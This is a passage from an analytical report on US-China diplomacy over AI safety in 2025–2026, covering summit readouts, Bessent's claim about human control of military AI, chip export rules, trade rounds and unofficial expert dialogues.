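Most of the results in Washington had little to do with AI, and many of these were more precise than the AI commitments. The two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China committed to importing at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. The results also included two pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The Chinese list of results has three sentences on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described Trump's "unusual warmth" towards Xi and a summit with no major breakthroughs.

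Trump showed no wish to go further. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to a country it was leading "by at least a year". His remarks don't contradict the agreement, which requires neither a slowdown nor access to US technology, but they suggest that Beijing could expect little from the dialogue.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, he argued, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid anything that might slow it down or help the other. The talks on rare earths, the metals China dominates and American manufacturers need, support his point. Beijing had offered to extend a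 truce on their supply until the end of Trump's term, but according to WWNO the offer failed because of mutual distrust, even though both countries stood to gain from it.

The channel's defenders mostly accept that the results were small. McGuire himself said that dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson did not expect major breakthroughs in November, but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting by discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Some Chinese experts are similarly cautious. The scholar in aisafetychina called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects, including joint or parallel exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI incident. Tsinghua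 CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thought the clearest opportunity was to prevent misuse by non-state actors, which was also Bessent's stated aim in May.

The rivalry McGuire describes is a strong objection to joint limits on AI development but a weaker one to an incident channel, because one side can warn the other about a runaway agent without slowing down or sharing a model. Rivals also need such warnings more than friends do. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful even when tensions rose.

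The argument that a modest start will lead to more is harder to accept on trust, because people said much the same about the Geneva talks in 2024. The September agreement had two advantages over Geneva: a set month for the next exchange, and senior officials who were already meeting about trade. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between the presidents could. For AI, that would require officials to write the rules the two announcements left out.

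## What did the sideline meetings in Busan and Shenzhen add?

Trump and Xi met on the sidelines of APEC in Busan in October 2025 and in Shenzhen in November 2026. Neither meeting is known to have produced an AI commitment that both governments confirm. Including them avoids the impression, which Woodside and Lima alone could easily give, that sideline meetings between the presidents usually produce some agreement on AI.

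A meeting can still help an existing AI commitment. The presidents can reaffirm it, which shows their officials that it still has support, or the meeting can give those officials a deadline for producing results. As far as is known, Busan did neither for AI. Shenzhen was supposed to provide a date for follow-up, but the clearest result was some general support from both presidents for keeping AI under control.

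### Busan and the trade truce

The Busan meeting followed a rapid escalation over trade. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that when the presidents met on 30 October, they agreed to roll back some of their trade and technology controls for a year.

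It is unclear whether they also discussed the risks of AI. The truce affected the AI industry because it covered controls on who can buy technology, but such an agreement does not make anyone use the technology more safely.

Trump flew home straight after the meeting and skipped the APEC leaders' summit in Gyeongju. Xi stayed, and two days later he asked the summit to support a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. He said the organisation could set rules for governing AI and make the technology a "public good for the international community". Beijing had unveiled the idea earlier in the year, but Dawn reported that Xi had not spoken about it before. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

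The proposal could hardly have become a commitment between the two presidents, because Xi presented it to a 21-member forum after Trump had left, and the United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies. The proposal shows that Xi was willing to talk about AI governance that week, but in a setting where he could present China as a leader and did not need American consent.

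The Trump administration's lack of interest in AI risk at the time probably explains the absence of a bilateral commitment better than the trade crisis does. Trade also dominated the Washington visit in September 2026, when the two governments did agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. By the Busan meeting, the Geneva talks had lapsed, and there is no sign that officials had drafted anything on AI for the presidents to approve. In Lima, the text was ready when Biden and Xi sat down. The Busan and Lima meetings both took place beside an APEC summit in a third country, so the setting cannot account for the difference.

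The Busan meeting may have helped AI diplomacy indirectly. The truce calmed a dispute that could have prevented the state visits of 2026, although they might have gone ahead without it. Xi also announced in Gyeongju that Shenzhen would host the next APEC summit, which gave the two presidents a likely meeting place for November 2026.

### What Bessent expected from Shenzhen

AI was on the agenda for Shenzhen well in advance. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said senior officials from both countries would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks and ways to communicate about them, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported (*美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

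He gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the presidents' meeting would "advance" the SI Dialogue, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before companies release them, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

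This was one government's agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list testing before release or human authority over important decisions as subjects for the talks. China had agreed only to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.

### What the presidents said about AI

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a lakeside state guesthouse. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. The conversation continued into an unplanned lunch, which kept Vladimir Putin waiting for a three-way meeting, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

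The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The English text attributes this to Xi alone, so it does not support Bloomberg's report that "both sides" had pledged more cooperation on AI. The readout mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

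Only one sentence in the readout begins "The two sides agreed". It concerns an "action plan" for building the "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that the presidents had announced in May. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan, as The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reported. The plan might include AI, but nothing published so far indicates that it will.

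The White House had not released its own account by 20 November, according to CNA, and none is known as of 4 December. The omission was a choice, since the administration had published a fact sheet on Xi's September visit the day the visit ended. It also published the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen. China and Russia released similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026).

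In that declaration, the three leaders pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI or human control over nuclear weapons, although it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima statement. They also set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that the text had no ambitious goals, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. If the nuclear talks take place, officials could use them to develop the Lima statement, but the leaders have not asked them to.

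The rest of the evidence on AI comes from speeches and interviews. Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a White House briefing described in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent's remarks to CNBC appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

| Speaker and occasion | Position on AI |
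|---|---|
| Xi, Chinese readout, 19 November | The two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, speech to APEC leaders, 19 November | The United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" |
| Trump, Fox News interview, same week | He and Xi both want moderate regulation for safety |
| Trump, White House briefing, 20 November | He and Xi will create "joint guardrails, the two of us" |
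| Bessent, CNBC interview, 20 November | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions |

Trump's statements can be reconciled, because he objects to international bodies making rules for American companies, and guardrails that he and Xi write together would not require such a body. The guardrails are still a change from September, when he said he was reluctant to add any. He explained that super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ reported that he was also under pressure at home over technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

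He did not say what the guardrails would restrict, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. That fits Trump's remark at the same briefing that he wanted China to get only "older chips".

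### Bessent's claim about military AI

Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. If confirmed by China, it would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, and the Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Under the definition used for the other meetings, it is an American claim and not yet a commitment.

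Its scope is also uncertain because Bessent described it in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raised the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

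Suppose a general approves an offensive on Monday, and by Friday a fleet of drones has selected and attacked 300 targets without anyone reviewing them. The general has kept the narrower promise, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The broader promise would have required a person to take part in each of the 300 decisions. Armed forces could accept the narrower promise without changing much, but the broader one would rule out some of the main military uses of autonomous drones.

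Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The claim may still be accurate. At first only China announced the AI dialogue, and both governments confirmed it in September. This time the American side has made the announcement and the Chinese side has been silent. Xi's sentence about human control is at least compatible with what Bessent described. But confirmation is less likely than it was for the dialogue, which only committed the two countries to talk, because a rule on military AI would restrict their armed forces.

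### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Anyone shipping such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now needs a licence, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to CNA. The change took effect on the day the presidents met.

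China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips, although Xi said the two countries should manage disagreements constructively and prevent them from escalating. Trump had postponed tougher limits, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." That week he suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer ones had overtaken them.

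The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story in Mint. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Chinese officials would be discussing AI safety with the head of a department that had just helped restrict their access to chips. That gives them a reason to raise the rule whenever he raises safety, even if he sees no contradiction between the two.

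The meeting survived the dispute, which is some evidence that an APEC date is hard to disrupt. The dispute may have done more harm to talks between officials. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Bessent had openly complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict chip exports. Guo said that the Chinese could see "an internal fight" in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

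### Did the November round take place?

Both governments had promised in September to hold another exchange on AI by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had confirmed 27 November as the date. It also reported that officials were preparing the session within the trade consultations and had discussed the agenda and participant list online and in person.

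No other known report supports that date. As of 4 December, no known report describes a session on that day or any other in November, so the place, the delegations and any result are also unknown. The Taiwanese report also gave the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, which does not match the November deadline in the two governments' texts, so its other details need some caution.

On 3 December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited a *South China Morning Post* report that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who had led the September talks, did not appear to have held the follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen that Bessent had predicted.

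The round may have taken place without being reported. China Daily gave the September session only one sentence, so another could easily go unnoticed. The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, though neither is known to have done so.

Trade talks from the same month are a useful comparison. The Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed to create in May, first met by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). The board's agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced that a day later, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported. AI was not listed as a topic for either meeting. The ministry evidently publicises such sessions quickly when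 it wants to, which makes the lack of any announcement about an AI round more noticeable. AI officials had met earlier, in September, but trade officials had more to show by the end of November.

There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is working. On 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes found that the governments had not published the channel's rules or said who would staff it. No alert is known to have passed through it, but that is weak evidence that it isn't working, because the governments might keep an alert secret, or nothing serious enough to report may have happened.

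At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two countries to put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. His advice suggests that they had not yet settled these basic rules. The Free Press Journal reported that he and other Chinese specialists at the forum rejected American calls to slow AI development but saw room to cooperate on safety through the dialogue and the channel.

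The Shenzhen meeting therefore produced no confirmed AI commitment and only loosely reaffirmed the September ones. Xi endorsed communication about AI risk and Trump endorsed guardrails, but neither is known to have renewed the promise of a dialogue or a channel. The summit also gave the two sides a date for follow-up, but there was no visible follow-up on AI.

The crowded calendar may have been part of the reason. The presidents had met eight weeks earlier and expected to meet again in less than four, so officials could put off difficult work until the next meeting. Bloomberg reported that expectations for Shenzhen were low partly because of the December meeting. Biden's aides could not wait in Lima because he was about to leave office. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough capacity among institutions "to reduce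 the need for presidential intervention in every dispute".

### Plans for the Miami G20

In September, Trump and Xi said they intended to attend each other's summits, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump has since gone to Shenzhen. If Xi attends the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December, a bilateral meeting there would be the presidents' fourth of the year.

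Accounts of the preparations focus on trade and chips. The two governments had not announced when their agreed tariff cuts would begin, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" before Miami with the friendlier members of Trump's administration to prevent more export controls. None of these accounts mentions officials preparing an AI text, and Trump did not connect his "joint guardrails" to the G20.

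Officials could still use Miami to do the work they had planned for November, such as naming the offices that will run the incident channel. They may not have many more chances while relations are this friendly. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter chip controls after the new Congress convenes in January. He told CNA that China would probably respond by restricting exports of rare earths again.

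## What else have talks on neutral ground achieved?

In May 2025, a year after the official AI talks in Geneva, American and Chinese delegations met there to discuss trade and produced a joint statement in two days. Six more rounds of trade talks followed in third countries, and the presidents later adopted much of what officials had worked out there. Unofficial groups also met on neutral ground to discuss AI, often in more depth than the governments did, but their influence on government texts is much harder to establish.

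### Seven trade rounds in third countries

The Geneva statement of 12 May 2025 paused a tariff war. According to the text in Geopolitechs' *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva*, each side kept 10 percentage points of the tariff it had imposed in early April, suspended the other 24 for 90 days and cancelled its later increases. The statement also set up a mechanism for further talks, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the United States. The talks could take place in either country or in a third country that both governments accepted.

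The Woodside promise of AI talks had named no officials and no place. The trade statement was also a single text that both governments published, as the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025) and Xinhua's *Joint Statement on China-U.S. Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). Officials can therefore produce agreed text on neutral ground without a president present.

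The table follows CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, for the five rounds of 2025. The exact dates for London and Stockholm come from the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

| Round | Place | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geneva | May 2025 | 90-day tariff truce and a consultation mechanism |
| 2 | London | 9–10 June 2025 | Framework for carrying out the Geneva terms |
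| 3 | Stockholm | 28–29 July 2025 | 90 more days of truce |
| 4 | Madrid | September 2025 | Basic framework for settling the dispute over TikTok |
| 5 | Kuala Lumpur | Late October 2025 | One-year truce on some tariffs and export controls |
| 6 | Paris | March 2026 | Groundwork for the Beijing summit |
| 7 | Incheon, South Korea | May 2026 | Preliminary consensus on tariffs, trade councils, farm goods, rare earths and aircraft |
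| 8 | New York | 20 September 2026 | Several points of consensus on trade, and a first session on AI |

The Kuala Lumpur talks are the clearest case of presidents endorsing what officials had agreed in a third country. According to CGTN, officials settled the one-year suspensions there, and Trump and Xi adopted a one-year truce in Busan days later. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry still referred to the "joint arrangement of the Kuala Lumpur economic and trade consultation", as quoted by Global Times.

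The two rounds before the Beijing visit had a similar purpose. Sources cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris* expected the March session to help prepare "deliverables" for the presidents. *Details from China-US trade talks in ROK* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2026) reports that the seventh round took place at Incheon airport and had ended by the evening of 13 May, the day Trump's visit began. A week later, the Chinese commerce ministry listed what the officials had agreed, according to *China, US Make Progress on Tariffs, Agricultural Trade, Other Key Issues* (Zhang, 2026). Aircraft, farm goods and a trade board appear both in that list and in the White House's list of results from the visit. But the ministry spoke after the summit, so it may have credited the officials with some points that the presidents settled.

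Sometimes the presidents had to step in to save agreements that officials had reached. Disputes over mineral and technology exports had shaken the Geneva truce within a month, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and negotiators in London then agreed on how to carry out the Geneva terms and the results of the call. The Madrid round did not prevent the escalation that preceded the Busan meeting.

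### Place or negotiators?

Europe became "the neutral stage for dialogue" in 2025, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in China. Meeting in a third country may well have made the first talks easier, since neither government had to send negotiators to the other's capital during a tariff war. This is an inference, and it would apply less as relations improved. In September 2026, He and Bessent met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, and Bessent called the talks successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

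US–China talks in Geneva produced a joint statement on trade in 2025 but nothing comparable on AI in 2024. Since the location was the same, the negotiators' authority and what they had to offer are a better explanation for the difference. In 2024 the American delegation had ruled out any negotiation over export controls. At the trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, the United States suspended for a year its new rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the export controls it had announced in response. The trade negotiators could therefore bargain over the kind of restriction that the Chinese AI delegation had wanted to discuss.

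AI chips became part of the trade talks well before AI safety did. DW described a standoff in the summer of 2025 over China's dominance in rare earths and American limits on AI chip exports. Safety followed in 2026, after the Mythos model alarmed Bessent, who already had He as his regular Chinese counterpart.

But the first AI session took place at the New York round, and there is no sign that any of the seven rounds in third countries dealt with the risks of AI. The trade talks also continue without a venue. *Bessent and He Lifeng discuss US-China trade relations* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes a video call between He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer in early November 2026 and does not mention AI.

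The trade rounds therefore show that neutral ground can work when delegations have authority and something to trade, but the New York round suggests that such delegations do not need it. The method is also harder to apply to AI safety. When a government lowers a tariff on a set date, importers can check the new rate, and the government can raise it again if the other side cheats. A trade of chips for safety could not be checked or reversed in this way.

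### Company staff in Geneva and scientists in Venice

Staff from the North American AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* revealed the meetings in January 2024, and most of what outsiders know comes from that one report. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, as Firstpost (2024) relayed. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, according to IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* (2024).

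The subjects included misinformation and threats to social cohesion. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* noted that governments knew about the meetings. However, major Chinese developers such as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, according to DailyAI, which also reported that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. American companies were therefore talking to Chinese academics, who could not say what Chinese companies would do. No joint statement from either meeting is known. The second meeting was a few weeks before the Woodside summit, but the reports do not connect the two events.

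The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more open. They bring together leading scientists from China and the West and publish what the participants agree on. The third meeting took place in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organiser's account, names the host as the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American research group FAR.AI, working with the Berggruen Institute. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins also took part.

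The statement they issued, summarised in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asks governments to do three main things:

- prepare together for emergencies caused by AI
- adopt a framework under which developers have to show that their systems are safe
- support independent research on how to verify safety claims

Hadfield explained the first proposal to Meaghan Tobin of the *New York Times* by asking "who are you going to call?" if scientists detected a model that was starting to improve itself.

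Both Venice and Beijing suited this group. The participants met in Beijing earlier in 2024 and outlined "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. In Venice, they worked on ways to enforce them. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, called the Venice consensus the most substantive so far. However, this is a sponsor's judgement, and the Venice meeting, the group's third, could build on the first two.

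Two days after the Venice talks ended, governments meeting in Seoul published the blueprint on military AI that China declined to endorse. The Venice text and the blueprint cover different subjects, but the contrast suggests that agreement among eminent Chinese and Western scientists is weak evidence of what their governments will sign.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, who led the American side, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the teams had met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The organisers have not published a full list of locations. The teams met in Munich in February 2024 and planned to return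 a year later "on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference", so unofficial talks, like presidents' meetings, can evidently be scheduled around a larger gathering.

The dialogue's methods take time. In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, explained that if each country believes the other doesn't understand the flaws in its own systems and will deploy them anyway, each has a reason to cut corners too. The memos weakened that reason by showing each side that the other knew about the flaws.

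The teams also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios that did not reveal which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The scenarios covered accidents with conventional weapons, disinformation and, from the first attempt, nuclear use.

The talks also produced a glossary. Its first six entries include "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks of May 2024. The teams set the definitions published by each government's agencies side by side, so that readers could see where they differed. They did not write shared definitions, although China Daily called it a "shared glossary". The comparison is less than an agreement, but probably more useful to a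 negotiator than a vague definition that both sides could accept.

The same article reports that both teams had come to agree that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and bear responsibility for it. Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima several months later.

### Can an idea be traced into a government text?

Brookings has claimed some credit for the Lima statement. Kahl said the presidents had "endorsed this principle", and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, asserting that the dialogue's five years of discussions laid the groundwork for their decision. The dates are consistent with that claim. So is the wording, since the dialogue's principle and the Lima sentence both cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the American policy of 2022 was broader.

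But the similarity has other explanations. Sullivan had described the American goal in public in June 2023, and he too had spoken of AI authorising nuclear use rather than of warning systems. The idea may even have come to the dialogue from the US government. Kahl had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, whose administration adopted its policy of human control before the dialogue published its principle.

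Sullivan has praised unofficial dialogues, but in the same article he attributes the Lima statement to more than a year of negotiation between governments. Both he and Brookings have their own records to defend. No official has publicly said that the sentence came from the dialogue, and no draft showing this has appeared. Either would be stronger evidence. The dialogue may have mattered most in Beijing, where Chinese participants could have told officials that the principle was safe to accept, but this is a guess.

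Unofficial talks may also have contributed to the AI results of Woodside. In the same week as the Geneva talks of May 2024, unofficial experts from both countries met in Thailand to discuss military AI, as part of a series that had taken up the subject around 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes an anonymous participant, a former senior US official, as saying that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the results of Woodside without unofficial dialogues. The participant argued that the subject was so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the participant was assessing their own work.

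DefenseScoop provides better evidence of contact. The American team met Pentagon officials responsible for policy and new technology before it left for Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards. The group's ideas therefore had a direct route to at least one government. The article does not identify any text that the Pentagon changed as a result.

The incident channel of September 2026 resembles earlier proposals from Tsinghua, but the resemblance is the only evidence of influence. In May, a Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". A month later, the Tsinghua team behind the dialogue published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which Xiao Qian recommended stronger channels for major incidents and joint discussions on safety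 testing. The governments agreed on a channel in September, and Bessent later said he expected an exchange on testing. But American officials had been considering an emergency channel since the spring, and two years earlier Hadfield had asked whom to call. Several groups worried about the same danger could have arrived at the idea separately.

### What unofficial talks can do better

Unofficial experts have more time than officials. R. David Edelman, a former official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government cannot sit through "100-hour dialogues" or write 50-page studies of every question. He also valued the deniability of such meetings, which lets governments take up an idea or ignore it without having to explain why they changed their position.

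The extra time allowed the group in Thailand to work through exercises. In one, a weapon from "Blue-Land" hits an aircraft from "Green-Land" and kills the pilot. Blue-Land's government says the algorithm made a mistake. Green-Land has no reason to believe this, and the participants soon saw that neither the United States nor China would believe it either.

To be credible, Blue-Land would need records from before the accident, showing how it had tested the weapon and what errors it had found. Afterwards, it would need an investigation that Green-Land could trust, although no military is likely to let a rival lead one. It would also have to keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish proposed standards on these points. According to the anonymous participant, the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were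 not enough. Officials could use similar work to design the incident channel, which raises the same problem of proving that an incident was accidental.

Private meetings also allow people to speak more freely, with mixed results. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75% and asked whether the remaining risk meant "one dead American". The American who told the story thought the official might have been joking. An exchange like that could have ended official talks.

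Continuity is the best-supported advantage. The Brookings dialogue went from 11 rounds by January 2025 to 14 by June 2026, while the official AI channel was inactive. It had also continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. But Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the conversations harder and that tension between the countries had limited the progress of the talks.

### Limited access and no power to bind

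Access to decision-makers is uneven, and outsiders can see little of it on the Chinese side. The anonymous American in DefenseScoop described briefing old colleagues "over a beer" and added that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". There are some signs that it does. A former vice foreign minister chaired the Tsinghua centre when the Brookings dialogue began. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described the creation of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. But Carnegie attributed the government's support mainly to a wish to join global discussions, so officials may adopt the experts' proposal without sharing their fears.

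The people who attend are also not typical of their governments. They come because they think the risks are serious, so agreement between them is easier to reach and less informative. When a journalist at the Brookings event asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider said that nobody on the panel could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the participants were still waiting for comparable public documents from China.

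The official talks of 2024 went badly despite good contacts. By then the Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years and had identified the lack of common definitions as an obstacle. Ryan Hass, who helps to run it, called the official meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The experts' early glossary dealt with weapons, whereas the governments had planned to discuss the risks of advanced AI more broadly. Preparation by experts helps only if officials use it and it covers the subject they intend to discuss.

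Sullivan wrote that unofficial discussions "are valuable, and they should continue", but that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments. The record supports both points. By the spring of 2024, Chinese and American experts could agree that humans must control the final nuclear decision, but nobody could hold China to that principle until Xi affirmed it in November.

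## Why might leaders agree on what their officials cannot?

Presidents may settle what their officials cannot because they have more authority. They may also read each other better in person, trade concessions across subjects and give their ministries a deadline. These reasons apply to any meeting between them, including a state visit. A multilateral summit adds a scheduled date and a reason to be in the same place.

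### Authority and head-of-state diplomacy

Shortly before the Woodside summit, a senior White House official said Xi had gathered so much personal power that diplomacy at lower levels was often fruitless, and that serious diplomacy had to take place "at the very top" (BenarNews, *Xi and Biden reinstate direct military talks*, 2023). This is probably because Chinese negotiators are safer repeating the existing position than offering anything Xi has not approved. An American president who wants that position to change therefore has to persuade Xi.

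China has its own version of this idea, "head-of-state diplomacy", in which leaders set the direction of a relationship and their governments follow. Xi told Biden at Woodside that the two of them were "at the helm", according to the White House transcript. In Shenzhen he called the guiding role of head-of-state diplomacy "irreplaceable", CNA reported. The day before Xi met Trump there, Chinese experts credited leaders' meetings with guiding relations, managing differences and strengthening trust (Feng, 2026, *Xi welcomes Trump, meets Putin and Lee as APEC diplomacy gathers pace*).

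The doctrine also gives Chinese officials something to cite as their instructions. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that the key to keeping up the momentum was implementing the "consensus" the presidents had reached. In its statement after the 2024 Geneva talks, China promised to carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

Neither government is neutral on this point. The American official was promoting a summit, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that Xi's remark was aimed at Washington's foreign-policy circles. The 2025 trade rounds also count against the claim that lower-level talks are fruitless, since Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on joint texts without Xi in the room. Xi presumably approved them, but he could do that without meeting an American president, as he could have with the Lima statement.

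Trump's authority is more limited. He told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that the loss left Trump less room to deliver on his promises. It matters little for a non-binding promise on AI, which needs no vote, but more for a bargain involving chips, because Congress could tighten chip controls itself. A bill introduced in April 2026 would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

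### Reading intentions in person

Biden told Xi at Woodside that there was "no substitute to face-to-face discussions". Many scholars of international relations, however, regard such conversations as "cheap talk", because a leader who plans to break a promise will sound much like one who plans to keep it. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that the human brain can read intentions from cues that people pick up in person, and that leaders who meet can therefore judge each other with more certainty than bargaining theory predicts, even when they have strong reasons for distrust.

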